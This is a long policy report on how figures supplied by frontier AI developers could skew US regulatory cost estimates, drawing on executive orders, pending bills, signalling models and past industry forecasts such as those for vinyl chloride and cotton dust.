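# How Industry-Supplied Figures Could Distort Cost Estimates for Frontier AI Rules

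## How a US regulatory impact analysis gets its cost figures

A regulatory impact analysis is a government's estimate, made before it adopts a rule, of the costs and benefits of the rule and its alternatives. US federal agencies have had to prepare one for their largest rules since 1981. They often lack the facts they need, such as how many hours a new report takes to write, what an outside audit costs, or what a firm would have done without the rule. The firms that the rule would bind usually have those facts, but they would also bear the cost, which gives them a reason to overstate it. Campaigners for a rule, and an agency committed to one, have reasons to understate it. How far have regulated firms shaped official estimates in the past? And what would happen if an agency used figures from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to write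 a rule for them? Those developers hold most of the data on their own computing power, their compliance work and the abilities of their models.

In a regulatory impact analysis, a government examines its own rule, whereas in an algorithmic impact assessment, a company examines its own system, for instance to find out whether a hiring tool treats some applicants unfairly. If an agency required developers to write algorithmic impact assessments, it would have to count the hours they spent as a cost in its regulatory impact analysis.

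### From draft rule to court

President Reagan's Executive Order 12291 of 1981 required a regulatory impact analysis for "major" rules and told agencies, where the law allowed, not to regulate unless the benefits to society outweighed the costs. President Clinton replaced it in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which has been the basis of federal review since. It requires an agency to conclude that the benefits "justify" the costs, a looser test that leaves room for effects that can't be given a dollar value.

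The agency drafts the rule and its analysis together. *Consumer's Guide to Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Dudley, Belzer and colleagues, 2017) says the analysis should explain why the government needs to act, set out a range of possible approaches, and estimate the benefits and costs of the proposal and its alternatives. The agency then sends both drafts to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews significant federal rules and their analyses. OIRA normally has up to 90 days, during which its staff circulate the drafts to other departments and question the assumptions. They can also return the rule to the agency. Next, the agency publishes the proposal and takes public comments, commonly for 60 days. It has to answer significant comments, revise, and send the final rule back to OIRA for another review.

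After that, anyone the rule harms can sue. Executive Order 12866 doesn't give anyone a right to sue over a poor analysis alone, but the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets courts strike down a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", and judges have sometimes done so because of a flawed cost estimate.

Dudley and her co-authors, who include several former officials, broadly favor regulatory impact analysis, but they cite earlier work suggesting that agencies sometimes write the analysis to justify a decision they have already made. In those cases, a distorted cost figure may change the published justification more than the rule.

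Three settings determine how deep the analysis goes and how much its cost total matters. The president and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office that houses OIRA, can change all three without Congress. The Trump administration reset them in January 2025, and an agency starting a rule now would first have to check that they haven't changed since.

President Biden raised the dollar threshold for a full analysis from an annual effect on the economy of $100 million to $200 million in 2023, but it has since returned to $100 million. In 2017, when the lower figure also applied, Dudley and colleagues estimated that 80 or more rules crossed it in an average year. For an industry of five firms, $100 million is $20 million each, which would be a lot to spend on paperwork. But the threshold covers all effects on the economy, including those beyond compliance spending.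 A rule below the threshold also qualifies if it would materially harm a sector, competition or productivity. A frontier AI rule with paperwork costs below $100 million could easily need a full analysis once the agency added the value of delayed products.

Agencies write regulatory impact analyses using Circular A-4, a manual from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Executive Order 14192, issued on January 31, 2025, directed OMB to withdraw the 2023 version and reinstate the 2003 version. The two differ most visibly in their discount rates, which are 3 and 7 percent in the 2003 version and 2 percent in the 2023 version. The 2003 version also calls for agencies to formally quantify uncertainty when a rule's effects exceed $1 billion.

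Executive Order 14192 also set up a regulatory budget. For every new rule, an agency must identify ten existing ones to repeal, and OMB caps the net cost the agency may add in a year. A similar 2017 order called for two repeals. Dudley and her co-authors note that OMB said at the time that agencies still had to weigh benefits. But under such a budget, a rule's estimated cost is not only compared with its benefits but also counted against the cap, regardless of those benefits. An inflated estimate could therefore stall a rule that would pass a cost-benefit test even at the inflated cost. The 2025 order exempts rules that concern national security functions, and a frontier AI regulator might well claim the exemption.

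### The arithmetic

In its simplest form the cost side of an analysis is a multiplication followed by a subtraction:

cost in one year = number of firms × (hours × hourly wage + purchases) − spending that would have happened anyway

The agency does this for each year it expects the rule to be in effect. It then divides the figure for year *t* by (1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the discount rate, and adds up the results. Discounting makes costs and benefits in different years comparable, on the view that a dollar next year is worth less than a dollar today.

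The compliance cost of a rule is what firms spend to meet it, minus what they would have spent without it. The amount subtracted comes from the baseline, a forecast of what would happen without the rule.

| Term | Who holds the figure |
|---|---|
| Number of firms | The agency can count the well-known developers. Each firm knows whether its own training compute (the number of arithmetic operations it used to train a model) puts it over the line. |
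| Hours | The firms |
| Hourly wage | The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes averages by occupation. Only the firms know what their AI specialists earn. |
| Purchases | Auditors and suppliers know their prices. The firms know how much they would buy. |
| Baseline | Mostly the firms, though their published safety policies reveal part of it |
| Discount rate | OMB, through Circular A-4 |
| Number of years | The agency chooses |

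As a hypothetical example, suppose that to meet a rule, five developers would each need 10,000 staff hours a year at $150 an hour and $3 million a year of outside auditing. That is $4.5 million per firm and $22.5 million in all. If the developers already do a fifth of this work, the rule costs $18 million a year. If they already do three-fifths, it costs $9 million. A claim about existing practice can therefore double the total even when the hours, wages and prices are accurate. Dudley and colleagues advise readers to check whether the baseline accounts for other regulations and for how the market would have developed, and to look for results under more than one baseline.

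The discount rate affects near-term costs much less than distant benefits. A cost of $9 million a year for ten years has a present value of about $77 million at 3 percent and $63 million at 7 percent. Averting a $1 billion loss thirty years from now is worth about $412 million today at 3 percent and $131 million at 7 percent. A high rate therefore makes a rule look worse if its costs come early and its benefits come late. Firms can lobby over the rate, but they cannot skew it by supplying figures.

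Economists would like to measure opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative that society gives up, but the formula can miss part of it. Dudley and colleagues consider compliance spending often a reasonable stand-in for opportunity cost, but it fails for bans. A firm may spend nothing to comply with a ban on its product, while the people who would have used the product lose whatever it was worth to them. A rule that held back an AI model for three months would raise the same difficulty. The developer's staff might work few extra hours, but customers would have to wait and the developer would lose revenue. To estimate this delay cost, an agency would need to know when the developer would otherwise have released the model and how much people would have used it, and the developer has the best forecasts of both.

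The benefits of an AI rule are hard to estimate because there is no long record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate how often they happen. Analysts can still work out how effective a rule would have to be to break even, which the same guide recommends as a useful supplement. A rule that costs $9 million a year and guards against an accident that would do $1 billion of damage breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of that accident by 0.9 percentage points. If the rule costs $18 million a year, it has to lower the chance by 1.8 points. The cost estimate determines the required reduction in risk, so an error in that estimate directly affects whether the rule appears justified.

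### Questions for an industry of five

An agency that lacks a figure can ask for it, but the Paperwork Reduction Act requires clearance from OMB before a federal agency puts identical questions to ten or more persons within twelve months. Companies count as persons, and the requirement covers voluntary surveys as well as compulsory reports. The agency has to publish its plan for 60 days of comment, estimate the burden hours (the staff time it expects the answers to take), and submit the package to OIRA, which then has up to 60 days to decide. These two periods can take about four months, not counting the time to write the questions or read the replies. An agency that needs figures sooner can avoid the procedure by questioning no more than nine firms.

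This could make frontier AI an easy industry to survey. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs, well under ten. But under OMB's regulations, questions addressed to all or a substantial majority of an industry are presumed to go to ten or more persons. An agency can rebut that presumption with evidence that the real number is smaller, and OMB makes the final decision. The outcome would depend on how the agency defined the industry. The count of five includes only the leading labs. The number of companies that have trained a model above some compute threshold (the amount of training compute at which a rule starts to apply) could be larger, and it grows as computing gets cheaper.

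The exemption for requests to fewer than ten persons does not cover reporting duties inside a rule. OMB's regulations treat any reporting, record-keeping or disclosure requirement in a rule of general applicability as reaching ten or more persons, whatever the true number. An agency that required reports from five labs would still have to publish an estimate of burden hours and get it cleared. The Commerce Department set out to do this for the reporting rule for frontier developers that it proposed in 2024.

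The small number of firms also limits what an agency can do with their answers. A firm that reports double its true cost raises the average by 0.2 percent in a survey of 500 similar firms, but by 20 percent in a survey of five, where the agency has only four other replies to compare it with. Publishing the results is also difficult. Dudley and colleagues cite OMB guidance that outsiders should be able to reproduce important published results, at least approximately. But each firm could work out a good deal about its four competitors from an average of five replies, which gives all of them a good reason to ask for confidentiality.

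### Which frontier AI rules would need an analysis

Only agencies have to prepare regulatory impact analyses, so Congress can pass a statute without one. When a bill leaves committee, the Congressional Budget Office estimates its cost to the federal budget and, for large mandates, to private firms, but does not weigh those costs against the bill's benefits. The federal process also does not cover state laws. For a federal frontier AI statute, the full procedure would apply only to the rules that an agency later wrote under it.

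By early December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals of that kind. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, reports that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI and would let the government block dangerous models. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

The oldest is the FRONTIER Act. Its sponsors introduced it on July 23, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking page *US HB9925* (2026), and the House referred it to two committees. Representative Lori Trahan, who led the July version with Jay Obernolte, has since revised it, but Obernolte has not formally joined the revision. The July version would have taken precedence over new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act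 Is Congress's Best*.

Of the proposals, the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) best shows where cost figures would come in. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold confirmed by the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Developers' duties grow with their size. A "large" developer has had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and pay for an independent audit each year. A "very large" developer, with revenues above $5 billion and development spending of at least $10 billion, must also be assessed by a licensed verification organization. A forum post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, estimates that roughly five companies are in this top tier.

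All rules under the July text would go through the ordinary notice-and-comment procedure, and those large enough would also need a regulatory impact analysis. Two of the bill's provisions would draw on developers' figures even without that analysis. The first would let the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the compute and spending thresholds, taking account of gains in algorithmic efficiency and changes in the cost of training, both of which developers know better than anyone else. The second defines catastrophic risk as acceptably mitigated when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion in property. The safety standard would therefore include a cost-benefit judgment, and the developer would be the natural source for estimates of the benefits.

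Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, in a notice carried by Targeted News Service. In November, the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs had published an outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), that promised mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties. Hashim and colleagues judge the draft the strongest of the three proposals. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, cap how fast a developer's capabilities or development inputs may grow. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to December 3, would require a license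 before any release of an advanced model.

Most of the cost of a cap on growth or a licensing requirement would come from delay. The labor hours and audits that make up most of the FRONTIER Act's duties would matter much less, so an agency would depend more on developers' own forecasts.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September on another proposal, a Senate draft that combined a duty of care and a power to block models with an override of state AI laws. Anthropic, one of the developers such a law would cover, had been showing lawmakers its own draft bill, which leaked in October. The opinion piece *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called that bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. A developer that helps write the statute can affect which costs an agency will later have to count.

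States have acted before the federal government, which matters for the baseline. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, contains similar duties. Illinois legislators passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, a few weeks before the Future of Privacy Forum published *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the state measures with a federal draft. The think tank CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, sees an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks.

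A federal rule requiring the same framework would add little cost, because developers already write one. A rule that replaced the state laws might even save them money. That was a real possibility in June, when Obernolte and Trahan circulated the Great American AI Act, the long draft that led to the FRONTIER Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on the draft's override clause, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the clause could apply to all three state frontier laws.

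It is harder to decide whether the baseline should include steps that developers take under pressure from the White House. An executive order in the spring set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, Roll Call reported. By December, according to Hashim and colleagues, the White House's SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. If a later rule made such audits compulsory, the agency would count none of their cost if it assumed that developers would have kept their auditors anyway, and all of it if it assumed that they would have dropped them once the pressure eased. Only the developers know their own plans, and they would have an interest in saying that they would have dropped the auditors.

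The time available may determine how much an agency can check. Under the July FRONTIER text, the Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to issue the first rules. Two OIRA reviews of up to 90 days each and the usual 60-day comment period already add up to 240 days, though OIRA can finish sooner. A survey that needed clearance would take another four months. Most of the SAFE draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call that wait the draft's biggest problem, but it would leave time for a proper survey. On the 180-day schedule, a new office with few staff of its own would probably have to base its estimate on whatever the developers chose to send.

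## What counts as manipulating a figure, and who gains from it

An office that bases its estimate on whatever figures developers send can get the total wrong for several reasons, including manipulation. Input manipulation means supplying, withholding or framing a figure to move the result of an analysis rather than to make it accurate. A practical test is whether the same people would have sent the same figure, in the same form, if they had only wanted the agency to get the right answer.

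A firm that does its best and gets the number wrong has made an honest error. Open advocacy is meant to change the result, but it uses arguments the agency can weigh for itself, such as the argument that a 7 percent discount rate suits the case better than 3 percent. Regulatory capture means an agency has come to serve the industry it regulates. A captured agency would favor the industry even with perfect figures, whereas manipulation misleads officials who are trying to get the answer right. An agency can also be biased itself if it wants a certain rule and writes the analysis to support it, even when the outside figures are sound.

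Researchers who study large public works similarly distinguish optimism bias, where planners fool themselves, from strategic misrepresentation, where they deliberately mislead others. Most cost-benefit analyses allow for neither. They assume that estimates are more or less accurate and unbiased, as Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021) point out in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*.

### Five forms

The table uses the hypothetical developer from the earlier arithmetic. That developer would need 10,000 staff hours a year at $150 an hour, plus $3 million of outside auditing, for a total of $4.5 million.

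| Form | What the developer does | Annual cost it leads the agency to use |
|---|---|---|
| A false number | It expects 10,000 hours and reports 20,000. | $6 million instead of $4.5 million |
| A true but unrepresentative number | It reports the 20,000 hours from a year with an unusual number of launches. An ordinary year takes 10,000. | $6 million instead of $4.5 million |
| Selective inclusion | It counts the audit fees but leaves out the $1 million that audits save it on insurance. | $4.5 million instead of $3.5 million |
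| A chosen baseline | It already does three-fifths of the work but measures the cost against a world in which it does none. | $4.5 million instead of $1.8 million |
| Silence | It has found a way to do the work in 5,000 hours and doesn't mention it. | $4.5 million instead of $3.75 million |

Of the five kinds of manipulation, only the false number is a lie. An agency that verified every figure it received would still miss the other four, including the baseline, which causes the largest distortion in this example.

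### Hard cases

Suppose an agency asks a manufacturer what a filter would cost at a typical plant, and the manufacturer sends an accurate figure for its oldest plant, where a filter would be most expensive. This is manipulation if the manufacturer lets the agency believe that plant is typical, but not if it says in the covering letter which plant the figure is for, or if nobody at the company has worked out the cost at any other plant.

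A firm that sincerely overestimates its costs is not manipulating the figure. A compliance director who has watched earlier projects overrun may honestly forecast 20,000 hours, though the agency's total will be just as wrong as if she had made the number up. But suppose her company asked three teams for estimates, got 6,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours, and sent the agency only the highest. That counts as manipulation even if the team that produced the estimate believed it, because the managers chose it for the result it would give.

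Companies can also avoid measuring how cheaply they could comply. A firm that does this has no figure to withhold, so strictly speaking the definition doesn't cover it, although the agency ends up just as ignorant. A firm may also withhold a figure for reasons unrelated to the analysis, such as protecting a trade secret.

Outsiders can rarely tell which of these happened. In well-known historical cases, an industry's forecast has differed from what compliance later cost. Such a gap is evidence of error and perhaps of bias, but only internal documents or testimony can establish intent. An agency should correct a biased figure whatever the cause. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy, because a penalty for false statements may deter lying but will do little to correct sincere pessimism.

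### Which way the motives point

Critics often accuse interest groups of including or excluding significant costs to influence the outcome. One encyclopedia entry that repeats this accusation cites *The Positive Biases of Technology Assessments and Cost-Benefit Analyses*, a chapter by Huesemann and Huesemann in *Techno-Fix*, a 2011 book critical of technological optimism. Huesemann and Huesemann argue that each step of a standard analysis contains ambiguities that help produce favorable verdicts on new technologies, even ones of little or no benefit. One of their main complaints is that analysts can leave out costs that fall on other people by choosing where to draw the boundary of the analysis.

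The chapter therefore supports the idea of selective inclusion, but it describes a technology's promoters leaving out costs. It is not evidence that regulated firms inflate compliance costs. The publisher's summary also describes the exploitation as done "knowingly or unknowingly", which is a weaker charge than manipulation. An AI developer could have a motive both to leave out the harms a model might do and to overstate compliance work, because the first makes a rule look less beneficial and the second makes it look more expensive.

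Most regulated firms usually gain from a high cost estimate. The main exception is a firm whose competitors would bear higher costs under the rule than it would. *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) gives the example of a regulation that adds $10 to one firm's cost per unit and $20 to its competitors'. The first firm comes out ahead unless customers readily stop buying when prices rise. If the market price rose by $15, it would earn $5 more on every unit while its competitors earned $5 less. That firm would want the rule to pass, so it gains from a low estimate.

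S.C. Johnson was in roughly this position in the 1970s, when makers of aerosol sprays were opposing a ban on chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) propellants. By then its water-based alternative was two decades old, and few of its sprays still contained CFCs. The company announced that it would remove them altogether, which gave officials accurate information that a ban was feasible and also served its own interests.

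Frontier developers could have the same motive, though probably not because of paperwork costs. A fixed cost of $4.5 million a year is 0.09 percent of revenue for a company with sales of $5 billion and 9 percent for one with sales of $50 million, the revenue floor for a "large" developer in the July FRONTIER text. But that text counts a developer as large only if it has also spent $1 billion on development, and a company that can raise that much can pay an auditor. A license that takes months to obtain would hurt a newcomer more than paperwork would, and so would a compute threshold set just low enough to cover it.

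Supporters of a rule gain when estimates leave out some of its costs. A campaign group might count audit fees but omit the value lost when products are delayed, which would understate the total even if every number in its submission were correct. Supporters and industry have similar motives, but campaigners seldom have figures on a firm's staff hours, so they can omit or dispute such figures more easily than they can supply false ones.

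When an agency proposes to repeal a rule, the avoided compliance costs count as savings and the lost benefits count as costs. The rule's opponents still gain from a high compliance figure, but they also gain from leaving out the costs of repeal, just as supporters gained from leaving out compliance costs when the rule was new. A firm that has already paid to comply may want to keep the rule, since repeal would help competitors that haven't.

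*Reckoning With Conservatives' Bad Faith Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a report from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, collects cases from President Trump's first term. In 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) valued the wetland benefits of a clean-water rule at $306 million to $501 million. When the EPA and the Army Corps of Engineers proposed repealing the rule in 2017, they left those benefits out of their main analysis as too uncertain. The EPA had also estimated that a rule on mercury from power plants would bring $37 billion to $90 billion a year in benefits, nearly all of them from incidental cuts in other pollutants such as soot. In 2020 it excluded those incidental benefits and put the total at $4 million to $6 million, against costs of at least $7.4 billion.

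Agencies rather than firms made these choices, and some are defensible, since old studies do go out of date and soot has its own rules. A third case comes closer to showing intent. The Labor Department reportedly had an estimate that a rule on pooled tips could move billions of dollars from workers to employers. According to press accounts cited in the think tank's report, senior officials ordered staff to change the method to shrink the estimate, then left it out of the proposal anyway.

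### How much an agency can learn from claims it can't check

If officials know that a firm wants a high estimate, they can discount what it tells them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much information the sender still conveys when both sides understand each other's incentives. Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk, because a false message carries no direct penalty for the sender.

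*Module 4*, a set of Duke University lecture slides (Jiang, 2025), solves a simple version that carries over easily to compliance costs. The true cost *m* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, where 1 might stand for $10 million. The firm knows *m* and the agency doesn't. The agency picks an estimate *y* and wants it to equal *m*, so its payoff is −(*y* − *m*)². The firm wants the estimate to exceed *m* by *b*, so its payoff is −(*y* − *m* − *b*)². Let *b* be 0.05, or $500,000.

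The agency can't rely on a firm to report its exact cost. If the agency took reports at face value, a firm with a cost of 0.40 would report 0.45. An agency that expected this would subtract 0.05, so the firm would report 0.50, and so on. The agency can still rely on reports that use a few broad categories, if these are wide enough that a firm moving up to the next one would overshoot the estimate it wants. The firm reports "low", "middle" or "high", and the agency uses the midpoint of that range as its estimate.

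A firm whose cost lies exactly on the boundary between two categories must be indifferent between them, or firms close to it would switch. It wants an estimate equal to the boundary plus *b*, so that point must lie halfway between the midpoints of the two categories. Each category is therefore wider than the one below it by 4*b*, which here is 0.2. If the lowest has width *w*, three categories take up 3*w* + 0.6. Setting that equal to 1 gives a *w* of 0.133 and cut-offs at 0.133 and 0.467. Four categories would need more than 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2, which exceeds the full range of 1.

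So the agency can learn at most whether the cost is below $1.3 million, between $1.3 million and $4.7 million, or above $4.7 million. Its estimates for these three ranges would be about $0.7 million, $3 million and $7.3 million. The top range is four times as wide as the bottom one, so the agency learns least from a claim of high cost.

With *N* categories the average squared error is 1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3. The last column below gives its square root.

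| How much higher the firm wants the estimate (*b*) | Most messages the agency can tell apart | Typical remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (nothing conveyed) | 0.29 |

In this model the agency's estimates are right on average, because it allows for the firm's motive. But they are less precise, which hurts the firm too. With *b* at 0.05, the firm's average loss is about seven times what it would be if it could commit to telling the truth. A firm can push the average estimate up only if something in the model fails. The agency might underestimate how much the firm wants a high figure. Or it might see the bias and still use the number, because it has nothing else to put in the record and can't justify a discount. Both seem quite likely for a new office with a deadline.

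The model also assumes a moderate firm, one that wants the estimate a little above the truth. A firm that wants the highest possible number can't credibly convey anything about a single cost, but it may be able to convey something useful about two. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, gives the example of a seller who raises the chance of a sale from one-half to two-thirds by telling a buyer which of two goods is better. The same reasoning applies to a firm that wants the agency to estimate the highest possible total for an audit requirement and a reporting requirement, each equally likely to cost anything from 0 to 1. If the firm says the audit costs more, the agency estimates two-thirds for the audit and one-third for the reporting, and it swaps those estimates if the firm says the reporting costs more. The total is 1 either way, so the firm gains nothing by lying about which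 costs more.

An agency might therefore get better answers by asking developers to rank requirements by cost than by asking for dollar amounts. Wolitzky cautions that such results may be fragile, since they require the sender, here the developer, to be exactly indifferent between the answers it could give. A developer that particularly disliked outside auditors would rank the audit first regardless of its actual cost.

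### Proof, penalties and silence

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most earlier theory into cheap talk and models in which a sender can withhold information but can't lie, because the receiver can verify whatever the sender discloses. Most figures for a rule fall somewhere between the two. An agency can check an invoice for last year's audit, but not a forecast of staff hours under a rule that doesn't exist yet. It would also struggle to punish a company for a wrong forecast, because the forecast may have been sincere.

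Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued in 1981 that firms able to prove their costs can't hide them by staying silent. Suppose again that costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that firms want their costs to look high. If the agency assumes that a silent firm has the average cost of 0.5, every firm above 0.5 will produce its invoices. The firms still silent now average 0.25, so those above 0.25 come forward as well. This continues until only the firms with the lowest costs have any reason to stay silent, and the agency can infer from a firm's silence that compliance costs it almost nothing.

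The argument holds only if the agency knows that the firm has the figure. If half of the firms have never worked out their costs, the agency can't assume that every silent firm has low costs, and firms that do have low costs can hide among those that don't know. In the uniform example, the process then stops at 0.41. Firms that know their cost is below that stay silent, and the agency assigns 0.41 to every silent firm. A firm that could comply for 0.05 therefore gets an estimate about eight times its true cost by staying silent.

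Coglianese and colleagues describe the same problem in practice. A regulator that gets no information often can't tell an uncooperative firm from one with nothing to disclose. A partial answer is even harder to judge, because the regulator can't see what was left out. Eli Lilly applied to market the drug Oraflex without disclosing deaths abroad associated with it. By the time the company withdrew the drug and pleaded guilty, Oraflex had reportedly caused about fifty deaths in the United States. When the EPA offered a five-year amnesty for studies of toxic substances that companies should have handed over earlier, it received 11,000 studies it hadn't known it was missing. Some companies said the reporting rules had been ambiguous, so not every missing study was a case of concealment.

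Penalties help deter false statements that an agency can later disprove. Companies that failed to report under the toxic substances law faced fines of up to $25,000 a day, and since 2002 chief executives have had to certify their companies' financial filings personally. Repeated dealings can discourage exaggeration even in forecasts, because a firm that warns of closure before every new rule and never closes loses credibility with long-serving officials. A new AI regulator would not have that history with the firms it oversees.

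A company could also refuse to hand over its data and then sue the agency for not considering them, according to the Center for American Progress. The center raises this objection to a Transportation Department rule from Trump's first term, which told the department to use the best and most relevant data "known to the Department." That phrase would seem to give the department a defense. The threat would be more serious under a rule without it.

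### How regulators break an industry's silence

Coglianese and his co-authors point out that one firm's disclosure can hurt all the others. An industry that wants to keep regulators ignorant therefore has to keep every member quiet.

They illustrate this with two firms. If both stay silent, each gets a payoff of 10. If one talks alone, it gets 8 and the other gets 0, and if both talk, each gets 6. Neither firm gains by talking while the other is silent, so silence is stable. If firm B would benefit from the rule, however, it gets 11 for talking alone. B will then talk whatever A does, since 11 is more than 10 and 6 is more than 0. A can foresee this and talks too, because in this version it gets 4 for talking and 0 for staying silent. Even if A only suspects that B would benefit, it may decide to talk before B does.

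Coglianese and colleagues derive two strategies for regulators from this. Regulators can look for the firm with the least to lose, such as S.C. Johnson, or for employees willing to talk. They can also change the payoffs, with penalties for withholding information, rewards for cooperation, or a credible threat to regulate anyway on worse information. Coglianese and colleagues argue that both strategies work best in private, because other firms punish a company that cooperates with regulators. They quote a former retail executive who recalled competitors trying to delay his firm's new construction. They conclude that administrative law should leave some room for unrecorded conversation, and not treat more transparency as always better.

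Their examples make a good case that informal contact brings out facts an industry would rather hide, but it is less clear that such contact protects an agency against slanted figures. For clarity, they assume that a firm discloses either everything, truthfully, or nothing, and they acknowledge that this leaves out selective and slanted release. Rivals and critics can challenge a slanted figure in a public docket, but not one that an official hears over the telephone. Competitors could also probably identify an informant, since the industry has about five leading developers.

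They do recommend cross-checking. When similar firms report different costs, they say, the low reports deserve more belief, other things being equal, because high ones are self-serving. But a low figure goes against a firm's interest only if the firm would lose from the rule. If a developer expects the rule to hold back its competitors, its low figure is as self-serving as a high figure from a firm that would lose from it. The agency therefore has to work out whether each firm would gain or lose before deciding whose figure to trust.

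### When the agency shades its own analysis

The agency also has to persuade the White House staff at OIRA who review its rule. It knows more about the rule than they do, and it may want a stricter or looser one than the president does. Chen (2017), in *Essays on the Cost-Benefit Administrative State*, adapts Crawford and Sobel's model to this relationship. The agency is now the sender and its analysis is the message. OIRA can accept the analysis or spend resources investigating it. Depending on how much an investigation takes, OIRA reviews every analysis, none of them, or only some.

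As in the original model, the agency's analysis is less informative when the goals of the agency and the White House differ more. Chen also finds, less intuitively, that when OIRA reviews selectively, the analysis becomes less informative as OIRA gets better at uncovering what the agency knows. The agency, like OIRA, wants the final rule to fit the facts, so it has some reason to invite a competent review, and that limits what it can credibly convey in the analysis.

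Chen also adds an onlooker, such as a court or a congressional committee, with some power over how strict the final rule will be. The agency communicates more precisely if the onlooker's views are fairly moderate. If they are extreme, even an agency that agrees entirely with the White House will fudge its analysis, because the onlooker also reads it. These results come from a stylized model and don't measure how often agencies shade their figures or by how much.

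Both kinds of distortion could affect the cost estimate for a frontier AI rule. Developers opposed to the rule might overstate their hours, and an office set up to regulate them might trim the total before sending it to OIRA. If a developer inflates a figure by 50 percent and the office then cuts it by a third, the published number is exactly right, but readers of the analysis would have no way to know that.

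## Industry cost forecasts compared with what compliance cost

If firms inflate the cost figures they give to agencies, their forecasts from before a rule takes effect (*ex ante*) should be higher than estimates made afterwards (*ex post*). Few researchers have compared the two, and much of the evidence comes from two works published in the 1990s.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995) examines eight rules from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). In six cases, the industry argued, with varying force, that the rule would be unworkable. In five of those six, it then complied without much trouble. In a 1997 article in The American Prospect, a liberal magazine, Goodstein and Hodges collected about a dozen comparisons of forecast and later costs, mostly for pollution and workplace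 rules. Every forecast exceeded the later cost, and all but one were at least double it.

However, most of the forecasts Goodstein and Hodges collected came from agencies or their consultants. Of the nine entries in their main list, only two include a cost figure from the regulated industry. In the late 1970s, chemical companies predicted that controlling benzene emissions would cost $350,000 per plant, but the plants soon switched to other chemicals and the cost almost disappeared. The other industry figure, from carmakers, appears in the table below.

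| Rule | Industry's forecast | Agency's figure | Outcome | Source of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride, 1974 | Limits below 50 parts per million "all but impossible to meet" | None of its own. Its consultant said about $1 billion. | $228–278 million, at a limit of 1 part per million | Later survey of the companies |
| Cotton dust, 1978 | $543 million for equipment, at somewhat looser limits | $656.5 million in all, or $280.3 million a year for textile makers | $82.8 million a year for textile makers | Study from the early 1980s |
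| Sulfur dioxide, 1990 | $1,500 a ton | $750 a ton | Permits at about $100 a ton in 1997 | Market price |
| CFCs in car air conditioners | $650–1,200 per car (1993) | For all CFC uses, $3.55 per kilogram (1988) | $40–400 per car | An estimate from 1997 |

### Vinyl chloride

Manufacturers make PVC plastic from vinyl chloride, a gas that had caused a rare liver cancer in some of their workers. In March 1974 the Manufacturing Chemists' Association said that any limit below 50 parts per million (ppm) would be "all but impossible to meet" and would amount to liquidating a major industry. The remark appears on *Quote*, a page of the Cry Wolf Project's campaign site, which collects such predictions. OSHA then proposed allowing no detectable exposure, which in practice meant less than 1 ppm.

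By the hearings that summer, the plastics industry's trade association was offering to meet an average of 10 ppm, with a ceiling of 25, by October 1976. It also publicized a forecast by the consulting firm Arthur D. Little that the country could lose $65–90 billion of production a year and 1.7 to 2.2 million jobs. An August 1974 trade-magazine article, *Availability of Polyvinyl Chloride for Wire and Cable Threatened*, reported the forecast. The association had asked the firm what would happen if the supply of vinyl chloride stopped, so the forecast assumed that every PVC resin plant in the country would close at once, which would be the cost of the rule only if nobody could comply with it.

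OSHA set the limit at 1 ppm, averaged over eight hours. A federal appeals court upheld it in January 1975 and rejected the claim that it was infeasible, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Society of the Plastics Indus. v. OSHA* (1975). The rule allowed seven years for the engineering work, but the companies complied within 18 months. They spent about a quarter of the $1 billion that OSHA's consultant had forecast.

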